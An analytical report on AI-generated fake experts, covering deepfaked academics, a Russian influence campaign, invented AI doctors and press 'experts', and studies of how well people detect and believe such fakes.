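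Mearsheimer's office at the University of Chicago found 43 YouTube channels with fake videos of him, some in English and some in Chinese. In one video, with a Mandarin voiceover, he appears to say that American influence in Asia is weakening while Beijing surges ahead. AFP's *Whack-a-mole* (2026) reports that removing the channels took months. His office could report a whole channel only if his name or picture appeared in its title, description or profile image, so it had to file a separate request for each video, which kept one employee busy. Meanwhile, new channels appeared under names such as "Jhon Mearsheimer". YouTube eventually shut down 41 of the 43.

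He did not know about the fakes in Spanish, a language he barely speaks. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita found those and described them in *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes*. The channels were all created between October 2025 and January 2026. By February, they had published more than 200 videos of him and had over 170,000 subscribers in total. In most of the videos he wears the same clothes in front of the same background, with a robotic voice that sometimes changes between videos. Viewers may have attributed the voice to dubbing. Only six of the channels labelled any of their videos as altered or synthetic. Some of the 15 channels also carried fakes of the American investor Ray Dalio.

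One video accidentally revealed how its makers worked by showing a computer screen with HeyGen open. HeyGen is a service that generates videos of people speaking. Maldita used it to make a video of Mearsheimer discussing Ukraine in Spanish within minutes. Maldita did not have to supply a picture of him because his likeness was already in HeyGen's gallery, under the name David.

The network seems to operate from Pakistan. Four of the channels started posting clips of Pakistani village life, and another screen in the videos showed someone editing an online shop with a Pakistani phone number. This is decent evidence that some of the people involved are in Pakistan, but it doesn't show who they are or whether anybody hired them.

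The operators seem to care more about audiences than about foreign policy. They replaced some fakes with unrelated videos at the same web address, which preserved the view counts. For example, a supposed analysis of explosions at an Iranian nuclear site became a film of several men in a field. As of 11 February 2026, the channels were earning nothing from YouTube advertising. Rafael González, an AI specialist whom Maldita consulted, thinks the operators were using Mearsheimer to build up channels they could later use for something else. His explanation fits the switch to videos of village life better than a political motive does. It may not apply to the Chinese videos, whose makers nobody has identified.

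The economist Jeffrey Sachs has had similar trouble. He told AFP that his office struggles even to notice the fakes until they have been online for a while. In response, he has announced his own YouTube channel, and Mearsheimer said he planned to do the same. Viewers who suspect a video is fake can check the scholar's official channel. But such scholars also give interviews on other people's channels, so a video missing from their own may still be genuine.

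### Cloned academics in a Russian campaign

A campaign aligned with Russia, which researchers call Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679, has also cloned academics' voices. One of its fakes uses Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol who studies folklore. The video opens with genuine footage of him introducing his subject. It then cuts to a portrait of Volodymyr Zelensky, while a clone of Hutton's voice claims that the Ukrainian president is a vampire who feeds on the lives of his soldiers. The original talk was about vampires but did not mention Ukraine. Hutton and the university confirmed that the political statements were not his, according to The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims*.

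Hutton is off screen whenever the fake voice speaks, so the makers did not need to animate his lips. The Insider found the same method in fake videos of academics from Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton and Sciences Po in Paris. The cloned voices called for an end to sanctions on Russia and urged Ukraine to give up territory.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, examined 135 items that the operation posted on X in the first three months of 2025. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) reports that about 40% of the videos combined what looked like real footage with AI-generated audio. The operation cloned academics' voices roughly four times as often as those of people in other sectors. ISD thinks this is because the public sees academics as authorities but does not recognise them. Unlike the YouTube fakers, who exploit Mearsheimer's fame, this operation benefits from using academics whose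 voices and views few viewers know.

Few people seem to have seen the videos. Nearly all the posts got little attention from real users, and their likes and shares arrived within a single minute, which suggests they came from bots. One video, which claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine, passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. The operation may have an effect even without a large audience, because it wastes the time of the journalists and researchers it tags in its posts. An academic who appears to praise terrorists in a video could also face threats even if few people see it.

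The operation has kept producing fakes anyway. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts nearly 600 since September 2024, which use the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Most were made with the help of AI, including free consumer tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, describes 16 recent videos from the operation in which American actors such as Julia Roberts appear to tell people not to vote for Democrats.

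The evidence that the Russian state directs all this is circumstantial. The French agency Viginum has pointed to strong similarities with the Doppelgänger network, and the same people may be behind both. The Insider says Russian military intelligence and the defence ministry run Doppelgänger.

### The *Question Time* study

A fake opinion needs a script as well as a face and a voice. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can write such a script. The researchers took 520 answers that 112 speakers had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. Half the speakers were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and medical experts. The researchers then asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same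 questions in about 200 words each, posing as the original speaker. They gave it only the question, some instructions and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article.

In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 people in Britain read the answers as text and rated their authenticity (how likely the named person was to have said them), relevance to the question and coherence. Participants did not know that a machine had written some of the answers. Some saw one answer at a time, while others saw the real answer and the imitation side by side.

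Participants rated the imitations higher for authenticity, relevance and coherence. The researchers measured each difference on a scale where 0 means that neither version tended to get higher ratings and 1 means that every difference favoured the same version. When participants saw one answer at a time, the imitations' advantage was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence. The advantage in authenticity fell to 0.28 when people saw both versions together, and was 0.25 for a group who also read the speaker's biography.

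In another condition, the researchers attributed real answers to the wrong speaker, and participants rated these answers as clearly less authentic. So people notice when an opinion does not suit the speaker, and they might notice if a historian suddenly attacked Zelensky.

Participants were rating how well an answer fitted their idea of the speaker, so an imitation could seem more authentic than the speaker's real answer. GPT-4 Turbo worked from a short summary of the person's career, and many readers probably had a similar summary in mind, whereas real people dodge questions and say unexpected things. The study is therefore good evidence that an answer can sound just like someone without being theirs, and that readers should take little reassurance from the resemblance.

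It is weaker evidence about how well people can detect fakes, because nobody had asked the participants to look for them. The comparison also favoured the AI, because the panellists were speaking off the cuff on television, and a transcript of live speech looks clumsy beside polished prose. Herbold told 404 Media, in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that the setting was "a bit unfair" for this reason, at least as a test of coherence. The imitations rarely used phrases like "I think" and often repeated words from the question. Software could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, but this style did not make readers rate the imitations as less authentic.

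Text is also only part of a deepfake. A bad voice or an out-of-place blue shirt could reveal that a video is fake even if the script is perfect, and a familiar face could make a poor script more convincing. Participants did not say whether an answer had changed their minds, so the study cannot show how persuasive such fakes are. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and current ones can probably write better imitations.

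The researchers estimate that about 13% of the imitations took a different position from the real speaker. Readers thought that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer, but when the researchers checked 50 of these, only 13 took a different position. In another 14, the model had answered a question that the real speaker dodged. Readers did not rate imitations as less authentic when the content differed more from the original, so they apparently could not tell when the model had changed what the speaker said.

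The researchers had not told the model which position to take. Someone who wants a scholar to appear to support a particular cause would have to specify one, and readers might be more suspicious of the result.

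## Experts who do not exist

In February 2026 the Pravda Association, a Polish fact-checking group, described at least 30 social media profiles of supposed doctors who recommend a supplement called shilajit for all sorts of illnesses. The profiles target people in several European countries and direct them to Wellness Nest, the same shop that the fake Taylor-Robinson sent people to. These doctors are not famous and do not seem to be real people. The Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors on Social Media* reports an apparent shift from deepfakes of well-known doctors and scientists to self-proclaimed experts who suddenly appear online.

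The evidence for a shift is fairly thin, because the brief compares the 30 profiles with earlier news reports and does not count both kinds of fake over time. Fakers were still copying real doctors in Ghent in August 2026, so invented doctors may be adding to those fakes rather than replacing them. It is unclear who is behind the profiles. As with the earlier fakes, their links often contain what look like referral codes, but Wellness Nest denies the allegations.

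The same people often seem to appear under different names and nationalities, on accounts such as @dradrianovalli and @drmartinnovak. One advantage of inventing a doctor is that he can be presented as a local in any country, whereas few real doctors are famous in more than one.

### What changes without a victim

Taylor-Robinson learned about the fakes of him because a colleague recognised him, and he could then deny making them. "Dr. Valentine", an AI avatar in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers, has no real counterpart who could issue such a denial. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, spoke to a health writer named Coffman, whose relative had passed on Valentine's claims about hydrogen peroxide. When Coffman replied that Valentine was a quack, the relative answered that "this is a doctor and you're not".

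Because Valentine was invented, Coffman could only look for him on a medical register and report that she had found nothing. If he had been a copy of a real doctor, she might have found that doctor's denial and forwarded it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a denial, since registers are national and the relative could reply that Valentine practises in another country. An invented doctor also has no genuine interview to compare with the fake, and no official channel where a video should appear.

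Several defences that help real experts also fail when the expert is invented. The notice outside Jin-Shing Chen's clinic in Taiwan has no equivalent for an invented doctor, who has no clinic. Meta's facial recognition system protects Martin Wolf by looking for his face, but nobody has enrolled Valentine's face in it.

An invented doctor starts with no reputation and no audience, but social media platforms can supply both quickly. Maldita.es's *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) tracked 25 accounts, nearly all less than a year old, with 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. Some had over 200 times as many views as followers, so Instagram must have recommended their videos widely. Three of the accounts had Meta's blue badge, which is supposed to mean that Meta has verified the owner's identity.

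An invented doctor is also easy to replace. The "Dr. Marlon Campbell" account began with videos of a lemon in a white coat, then showed a doctor with Asian features, and now shows an African American man. Someone who impersonates a real doctor can switch faces too, but has to find another doctor whom viewers trust.

Rules against impersonation are poorly suited to accounts with invented experts. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) found 18 TikTok accounts with AI doctors in a few hours by searching for "doctor advice" and following TikTok's suggestions. Several copied real people, such as the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis. When Science Feedback sent TikTok the list, the company removed the accounts that broke its rule against impersonation. An account whose doctor resembles no real person might not break that rule, although TikTok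 also bans misleading AI content.

Other rules can cover experts who do not exist. Meta prohibits deceptive representations of identity, whether or not the identity belongs to a real person. Article 403 of Spain's Penal Code punishes people who practise a profession such as medicine without the required degree, with harsher penalties if they publicly claim to be qualified. Because this law protects the profession and its patients, no impersonated doctor has to come forward for it to apply.

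A case that journalists revealed on 1 December 2026 suggests how well such rules work in practice. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reports that Indicator and six partners found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts in the marketing of diet and health apps. They traced the apps to Kilo, a Lithuanian group with revenue of €404 million in 2025. Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026) says the partners analysed over 32,000 advertisements, which Meta's platforms had shown 443 million times in the EU. The fake experts included a "Dr Elizabeth Hartman" and an endocrinologist named "Richard Hale". Some of their pictures were made with AI, but others were stock photographs, so inventing a doctor does not require AI.

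Maldita.es reported 100 of the advertisements to Meta for breaking the Spanish law against posing as a health professional, and Meta acted on only 22. This doesn't show that Meta treats invented doctors more leniently than copies of real ones, because Maldita.es did not report a matching set of advertisements that copied real doctors. Before the investigation appeared, Kilo announced that it was withdrawing five products, auditing its subsidiaries' marketing and introducing rules on synthetic content.

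No individual could complain of being impersonated, because the experts did not exist, but organisations did object. Lithuania's consumer protection authority said there might be signs of fraud, according to 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“*. The World Medical Association warned that exploiting trust in doctors for profit is dangerous, as 15min's *Pasaulio medikų asociacija apie „Kilo“ tyrimą* reports. But both were reacting to an investigation by seven news organisations, and the advertisements had been running since October 2024.

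### Counting the accounts

Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (September 2026) identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that share supposed health advice and have a total of 81.5 million followers. Only 36.2% of the accounts, or about 84, post videos of AI-made characters posing as doctors, and Maldita.es describes just 37 as posing as doctors themselves. Many of the others feature healers or grandparents. The follower total therefore includes followers of accounts without fake doctors, and it counts a person once for each account they follow.

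The audience may be smaller than it looks, but all 29 of the Spanish-language accounts with apparent doctors published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% published unsupported claims about cancer. One of these apparent doctors, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", says that four fruits starve cancer cells, and tells viewers to comment "NATURAL" if they want an ebook. His comments section is full of that word, which makes the video look popular and may lead Facebook to show it to more people. One commenter thanked him for his advice and called him "doctor".

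YouTube has even more of these doctors. In July 2026, Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) listed 1,046 channels that use AI to spread health disinformation in 33 languages, with 23.7 million subscribers and almost 1.84 billion views. More than 77% of the channels dated from January 2025 or later. The oldest dated from 2006, before anyone could make an AI doctor, so it must have published something else at first or changed owners, and some subscribers may have subscribed for that earlier content. On Instagram, Maldita.es' *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) found 250 AI-made profiles with more than 53 million followers, again including many that do not claim to be doctors.

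Maldita.es was looking for fake accounts and says its YouTube list is incomplete. Counts like these show that there are many invented doctors and that some have large audiences, but they can't be used to calculate what share of health videos comes from invented doctors, because nobody counted the genuine ones.

In July 2026, Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, tried to measure how common AI-made videos are in TikTok search results. Its researchers opened a new account, so that their viewing history would not affect the results, and entered 25 search terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. They checked 1,198 of the top results by hand and found signs of AI in 235 of them, or about 20%. In the health searches, the figure was 40%.

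That 40% depends heavily on the search terms. For "health tips", 42 of the first 50 videos (84%) showed signs of AI, compared with 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". If all five searches returned about 50 videos, leaving out "health tips" would lower the figure to about 29%.

The figure is also not a count of invented doctors, because Hallam included videos that were only AI-assisted, and its reviewers treated AI-made music and repetitive scripts as signs of AI. The reviewers could therefore have counted a real doctor who added an AI-made soundtrack and missed a very good fake. The 28% for "doctor advice" is probably closest to what people want to know, but it also mixes fake doctors with other uses of AI.

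TikTok objected that the findings came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect its platform, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Hallam, whose report includes advice for brands, does have an interest in striking results, but TikTok also has an interest in a low number and could publish its own figure. Hallam described its method clearly enough for a sceptic to repeat the searches.

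TikTok's complaint about accuracy is stronger if people take 40% as the share of all health videos. The Next Web, for instance, describes Hallam's sample as the "most-viewed health videos" on TikTok, when it consisted of top search results. The share of AI-made videos among top results can differ greatly from the share among all videos. Suppose 100,000 videos match the search "health tips" and 2,000 of them, or 2%, are AI-made. If TikTok ranks 42 of those 2,000 in the top 50, a researcher who looks at the top 50 will find that 84% are AI-made.

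Search results are likely to overrepresent AI-made videos. Someone who makes videos with AI can post dozens of versions, title each one with the exact words people search for, and keep whatever ranks well. A busy doctor who posts once a week is unlikely to do this. If a platform pushed AI videos down its rankings, its search results would underrepresent them. Search results also differ from the feed TikTok selects for each user, and a new account may get different results from one with years of history.

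Hallam's figure is still informative about a new user who types "health tips" into TikTok. She will mostly see videos with signs of AI, whatever the share on the platform as a whole.

### How newspapers came to quote them

Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, has found many cases in which journalists did not check the experts they quoted. A careful viewer who looked an expert up outside social media, and found that national newspapers had quoted the expert for years, would reasonably be reassured because she would expect journalists to have checked.

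The best known of these experts is Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychologist in London. Vogue, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and many others had quoted her on subjects from white lies to how often to change a pillow. In *Virtual reality*, Waugh (2025) found that her main online presence was on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy shop. She was not on the British registers of psychologists, said she could not take calls and threatened to sue. Two months later, Press Gazette stated in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) that she does not exist.

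A former employee of the shop told Press Gazette that workers there also knew that "Dr Charlotte Cremers", supposedly a London GP, did not exist. In April 2025 her quotes were still online in a *Sun* article about reasons you might be turning blue, which can be a sign of low oxygen.

A sex toy shop can benefit when a newspaper quotes a GP on oxygen and links to the shop's website. Google treats links from respected websites as a sign that a site is worth recommending, so the link can move the shop up the search results even if no reader believes the expert. This incentive also explains why these experts will comment on almost anything. Some appeared to work in finance, such as "James Allen", whom CBS News and Business Insider quoted on investing. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Allen failed a verification process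 and did not answer repeated requests to prove that he exists.

The quotes usually reach newspapers through services where journalists post requests for comment. Public relations firms and companies pay to see the requests and reply by email with ready-made quotes. A chatbot can write such quotes on any subject. Laura Purkess of *The Sun* described one PR contact who often sends three or more comments within an hour of a request.

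Journalists may trust the service to have checked an expert, and readers trust the newspaper to have done so. ResponseSource, one of the services, said its background checks establish whether a client is a legitimate organisation. A real shop can pass that check and then offer an invented psychologist. Dan Simon, the chief executive of a rival service, Qwoted, talks of "real agencies representing fake experts with fake expertise". The freelance journalist Rosie Taylor told Press Gazette that many reporters are under great pressure to write quickly and quote several experts, so an emailed comment makes their work much easier.

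Earlier quotations make later ones more likely. An editor who looked up Santini in 2024 would have found her quoted in many publications. If none of those publications had checked that she was real, their quotations were no better as evidence than the agreement of the disciples of Goldman's guru, even though the faker did not control the publications.

Press Gazette has tried to measure the problem too. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in the British press. *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) examines the 50 most recent articles with phrases like "expert warns" from each of five British titles. In 24 of the 250 articles, or about 10%, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. The 10% figure does not apply to the whole press, because Press Gazette chose titles that had published fakes before and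 phrases that suit press releases.

An expert who cannot be traced may still exist. Press Gazette raised doubts about a relationship expert at a dating website whose photograph also appeared under other people's names. It removed her from its list after the company said that it had not supplied the picture and that she had 14 years' experience in the industry.

Some journalists now phone every expert they don't already know, and Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, but fake experts still appear in the media. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared more than 30 times in 2026, including in *Forbes* and *Vice*, before Qwoted removed her. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) could find no trace of her practice, and all her profiles led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers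 kits.

*Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, in which 64% said their publication could not reliably check for unauthorised use of AI. Press Gazette launched the tool, so, like Hallam, it has a commercial interest in the problem it is measuring. Software that detects AI writing would also miss some fake experts, because a human can write their quotes, and it could flag real experts who use chatbots to draft their comments.

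### Borderline cases

An AI presenter that reads out accurate health advice is not an invented expert if it is clearly labelled as AI and nobody calls it a doctor or dresses it as one, because nobody is claiming credentials for it. A hospital could use such a presenter and name the doctor who approved the script. Viewers would then be relying on the doctor, and Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority would end with someone who has the evidence.

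If the hospital called the presenter "Dr" and made up a career for her, she would become an invented expert even if everything she said was true. Viewers would believe her because they thought an experienced doctor was vouching for the advice, and they would have the same reason to believe her next video, which might be wrong.

An AI label does not fully solve this problem. In a video that YouTube labels as AI-generated, "Dr Castillo" claims that seven fruits kill cancer cells. Viewers who see the label know that software made the pictures, but they may still assume that a doctor wrote the words. A fake expert may also be labelled on one platform but not on another. "Dr Camille Reyes" has a label on YouTube, but not on the Facebook account where she gives similar advice.

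A real man with no medical training who uses AI to show himself in a white coat is a quack rather than an invented expert or an impersonator, because he exists and uses his own face. The Spanish law would be easier to enforce against him than against the owner of an avatar, whom the police would first have to find. His viewers make much the same mistake as Valentine's, but a count of invented experts should leave him out. Hallam's method would probably include him. Press Gazette's list of 50 would not, because it covers only people who appear not to exist. The list also leaves out real people with doubtful expertise, such as a businessman who gives newspapers advice on gut health and whose LinkedIn profile lists change management.

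Some invented experts supposedly have real people behind them. The travel company Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely published writer "Jessie Chambers" is not real, but said she represents the combined expertise of its staff. An essay-writing company said that "Rebecca Leigh", a supposed biochemist who commented on the carbon footprint of avocados, is one of its writers under a false name and photograph. Both may pass on real knowledge, but readers cannot check whose it is or whether that person has been right before.

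Fakers also do the reverse and attach a real doctor's name to an AI-made face. Science Feedback found French-language YouTube channels doing this kind of thing, and Silverman reports that the Kilo investigation found real physicians' names used without their consent. These are impersonated experts, even if the face belongs to nobody, because the name leads to a real doctor's credentials.

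## Whether people believe a fake expert

A fake expert can fail at three points. The viewer may notice that the video is fake, may take it for genuine but doubt the claim, or may believe the claim and do nothing about it. Researchers usually measure only one of these outcomes, though one does not always lead to the next. Someone can think the Taylor-Robinson video is genuine and still consider probiotics a waste of money. A video can also influence viewers who distrust it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a deepfake lowered people's opinion of a politician although they did not find it credible.

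### Telling fake from genuine

Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with fake scientists, reported in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*. They showed about 3,000 American adults, teachers, school principals and students short videos about climate change. The speakers were two scientists, Timothy Gallaudet and Richard Lindzen, and two young activists, Greta Thunberg and Naomi Seibt. Each viewer saw one video of each speaker, either genuine or a deepfake in which the speaker argued against their real view.

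Adults recognised 46% of the deepfakes as fake and about 57% of the genuine videos as genuine. Viewers could answer that they couldn't tell, so these scores are lower than they would be if everyone had been forced to choose. Middle school students did better on the fakes (58%) than on the genuine videos (50%), perhaps because they were more inclined to call any video fake. Students at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 80% of the fakes, but only 87 students took part, and the university is known for computer science.

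Adults did worst on Lindzen. They were 39 percentage points less likely to judge his video correctly if it was a deepfake, which nearly halved their score. Lindzen is a climate sceptic, but the fake showed him agreeing with most climate scientists. Viewers who had never heard of him would expect that view from an MIT professor. This can't be the whole explanation, because most groups also did worse on the fake of Gallaudet, which presented him as a sceptic. The results for the activists were more mixed. Perhaps scientific credentials made viewers less suspicious, but there was only one fake of each speaker, so the fakes of the scientists may have been better made.

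Adults and educators who said they had considered the video's quality were 20 to 25 points more likely to recognise a deepfake. Video quality is a less useful clue now because newer software produces fewer visible flaws. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults a mix of real footage and clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants judged 62.5% of the videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a study of 87 participants, found 60% accuracy.

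Participants in the larger study predicted their own scores fairly accurately, expecting on average to get 62% right, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were too certain about individual videos were also more willing to share them, and those who rated their own ability to spot AI highly tended to be more overconfident. However, the clips were silent scenes of everyday subjects such as cooking. A video of a professor talking gives viewers more to check, including his voice and lip movements.

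Checking the voice may not help people much in spotting a fake expert. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners correctly identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, which is more worrying for doctors who have spoken on podcasts. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find that listeners judge AI voices to be more human than real ones, an effect sometimes seen with AI faces.

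In the largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether voice clips were real or fake. They recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in a similar game in 2021, but the newer game included many voices from older kinds of software. Players caught only 61% of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for scammers to use. They had also become worse at judging genuine speech, which is relevant to whether fakes reduce trust in real experts. Detection software run alongside the game was right about 94.5% of the time, although such software often does worse on voices from unfamiliar systems.

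Participants in these tests are told to look for fakes, which gives them an advantage over someone scrolling through TikTok. But they also lack clues that a TikTok user would have, such as the account's name, a link to a shop or a relative who says the video is AI. An accuracy of 60% in an experiment therefore doesn't mean that 40% of TikTok users believed the fake Taylor-Robinson.

### The cold water experiment

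Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, invented an expert, Dr Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization, to test whether she could make people believe a false health claim. They filmed a research assistant and used the open-source program Faceswap to give her the face of a real doctor from a YouTube video. In the 38-second deepfake, Dr Jones says that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer.

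In May 2021, the researchers ran the experiment with 308 American Facebook users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group of 103 saw a Facebook post with the deepfake, another of 105 saw a text post that attributed the same claim to Dr Jones, and a control group of 100 saw an accurate post and video about a meteor shower.

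Everyone then rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One was that cold drinks after meals can cause severe diseases like cancer. The two milder ones were that hot water is better than cold water after a meal and that cold water causes digestive problems. The average rating was 3.10 in the deepfake group, 2.63 in the text group and 2.41 in the control group.

The 38-second deepfake video raised belief by about 0.7 points compared with the control post, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is a noticeable effect for such a short video, but its viewers still disagreed with the statements on average, rating them below the scale's midpoint of 4. The text post had no detectable effect.

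The evidence that the deepfake increased belief is fairly good. If it had no effect, a difference this large from the control group would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and less often once the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier beliefs about cancer. The evidence that it worked better than text is much weaker. The p-value for that comparison was 0.048 with the adjustment, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.122 without it. The adjustment is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a result that depends on it needs repeating with more people.

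It is also unclear why the video persuaded people. Both posts cited Dr Jones, so the experiment compares watching an expert with reading about one. It did not test the same video with a presenter who claimed no expertise, which would have shown how much the white coat and the mention of the WHO mattered. It also did not test an ordinary video of an actor playing a doctor, which might have persuaded people just as well. If so, AI mainly makes this kind of deception cheaper to produce.

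The deepfake also raised belief more among people who said they try hard to reach accurate conclusions about health. Lee and Hameleers suggest that these people may only think they are objective, and may have treated the video as a kind of proof. On average, the two groups were equally willing to check the claim. In the text group, people who considered cancer prevention relevant to their lives were more willing to check, but in the deepfake group relevance made almost no difference. These two patterns would be important if they held up, because they suggest that caring about the truth is no protection. But each rests on a p-value of 0.04 in a small sample, and the researchers tested several patterns, so either could be due to chance.

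The researchers measured the effect only immediately after participants saw the post, so it may have disappeared by the next day. Participants had also just completed a separate experiment with false articles about vaccines, and had rated a statement about cold water and cancer before they saw Dr Jones. Either could have made them more suspicious than they would have been on Facebook. But few people have strong views about cold water, and it may be harder to change their minds about a medicine they already take.

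### Video compared with text

Ching and colleagues searched for research on the effects of deepfakes up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers. Only six compared deepfakes with text or other simpler formats, and their results conflict. In two, participants rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text. Two others found deepfakes no more credible than text, and the last two found that deepfakes were no better at making people remember things that never happened. The reviewers concluded that speculation about deepfakes had gone far beyond the evidence. They also noted that few of the experiments had checked whether participants found the fakes convincing. A deepfake that failed to persuade people may therefore have just been poorly made.

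An Irish experiment with 443 people, which the review does not include, tested what an amateur could do. A student with no special training used publicly available tools to make fakes of two politicians. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the faked event when they read about it as text. This rose to 14% for the homemade audio and video, and to 25% for a better version made with a paid service. The fakes of Simon Harris made people less willing to vote for him, but those of Mary Lou McDonald did not affect voting intentions.

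Video is not always more convincing than text, partly because it gives viewers more chances to notice that something is wrong. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could tell real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from fabricated ones. In one experiment, participants correctly judged 57% of the transcripts, 81% of the audio clips and 86% of the videos with sound. They relied more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said.

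If flaws make video less persuasive, better software should help. In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, people recognised 83% of the fakes in which a voice actor imitated the president, but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice. The paid service's result in the Irish experiment also suggests that better software makes fakes more persuasive. Most Americans have also heard Trump and Biden speak for many hours, but few know what a particular glaucoma specialist sounds like. The older comparisons may therefore underestimate how persuasive current deepfakes are, though nobody has yet repeated the cold water experiment with one.

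Flaws in a deepfake may also make viewers doubt the presenter without stopping them from learning what he says. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, analysed the responses of 365 Americans who had watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses in September 2023. Some saw the original, while others saw versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Deepfake flaws made the lesson less credible but had little effect on how much people learned from it. This is only indirect evidence about whether people believe false claims, because the lesson was accurate and someone can answer a test question correctly without believing the answer.

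The review suggests how a fake that viewers distrust could still mislead them later. Psychologists call it a "sleeper effect" when a message becomes more persuasive over time, as people remember its content but forget why they doubted it. None of the experiments in the review could have found one, because they all measured the effects straight after people saw the deepfake. The Irish researchers contacted some participants a week later, when at least 86% could identify the earlier story as fake. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had asked the same people to look for fake stories the week before.

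Comparisons of text and video also don't measure how many people would see each one outside an experiment, where everyone assigned to the text post has to look at it. AI-made doctors on YouTube have huge audiences, and an unsigned paragraph giving the same advice would probably reach fewer people. Even if a video persuades each viewer no better than text would, it can persuade more people in total.

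### What makes a fake look like an expert

Someone creating a fake doctor has to choose a face, an age, a voice and clothes. In an experiment in Germany in early 2024, 491 people watched a one-minute AI-generated video about gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was either lifelike or cartoonish and either male or female, but the script was always the same. The researchers expected people to trust the cartoonish presenters more, because almost-human faces can be unsettling.

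Participants rated the lifelike presenters higher for expertise, integrity and benevolence than the cartoonish ones. The effects were small, with realism accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings of expertise and 4% for benevolence. Participants also rated the male presenters as more expert than the female ones, even though both said the same things. The cartoonish man received the highest average rating for expertise, 3.91 out of 5, and the cartoonish woman the lowest, 3.44.

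The experiment used only one video of each type, so people may have reacted to a particular face. The lifelike presenters also averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for realism, and newer software could do better. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, which combines results from many experiments, also links realism to trust and finds that half-realistic figures often seem uncanny. Neither study shows that viewers believe a lifelike presenter's claims, since people can rate a speaker as competent and still disagree with him.

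The expert's apparent age seems to matter more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, asked 294 people in Changsha, China, to rate the credibility of AI-generated doctors aged 25, 40 and 60. The median scores were 10, 12 and 14 on a scale from 3 to 15. A separate group of 300 people gave almost identical scores to pictures of real people. The researchers used still images with the ages written on them, which probably drew attention to age and exaggerated its effect.

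Preferring an older doctor is a reasonable rule, because a 60-year-old doctor usually has decades of experience. But it works only because people cannot choose how old they are. A faker can make an invented doctor look 60 by changing a word in the instructions to an image generator, and can choose the doctor's sex, accent and apparent nationality just as easily.

A uniform may matter less than fakers assume. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), participants watched a video of a patient asking a medical avatar questions. They said the written answers on the screen contributed most to their trust and the avatar's hospital uniform least. However, people may not know what influences them, or may not want to admit that clothing did.

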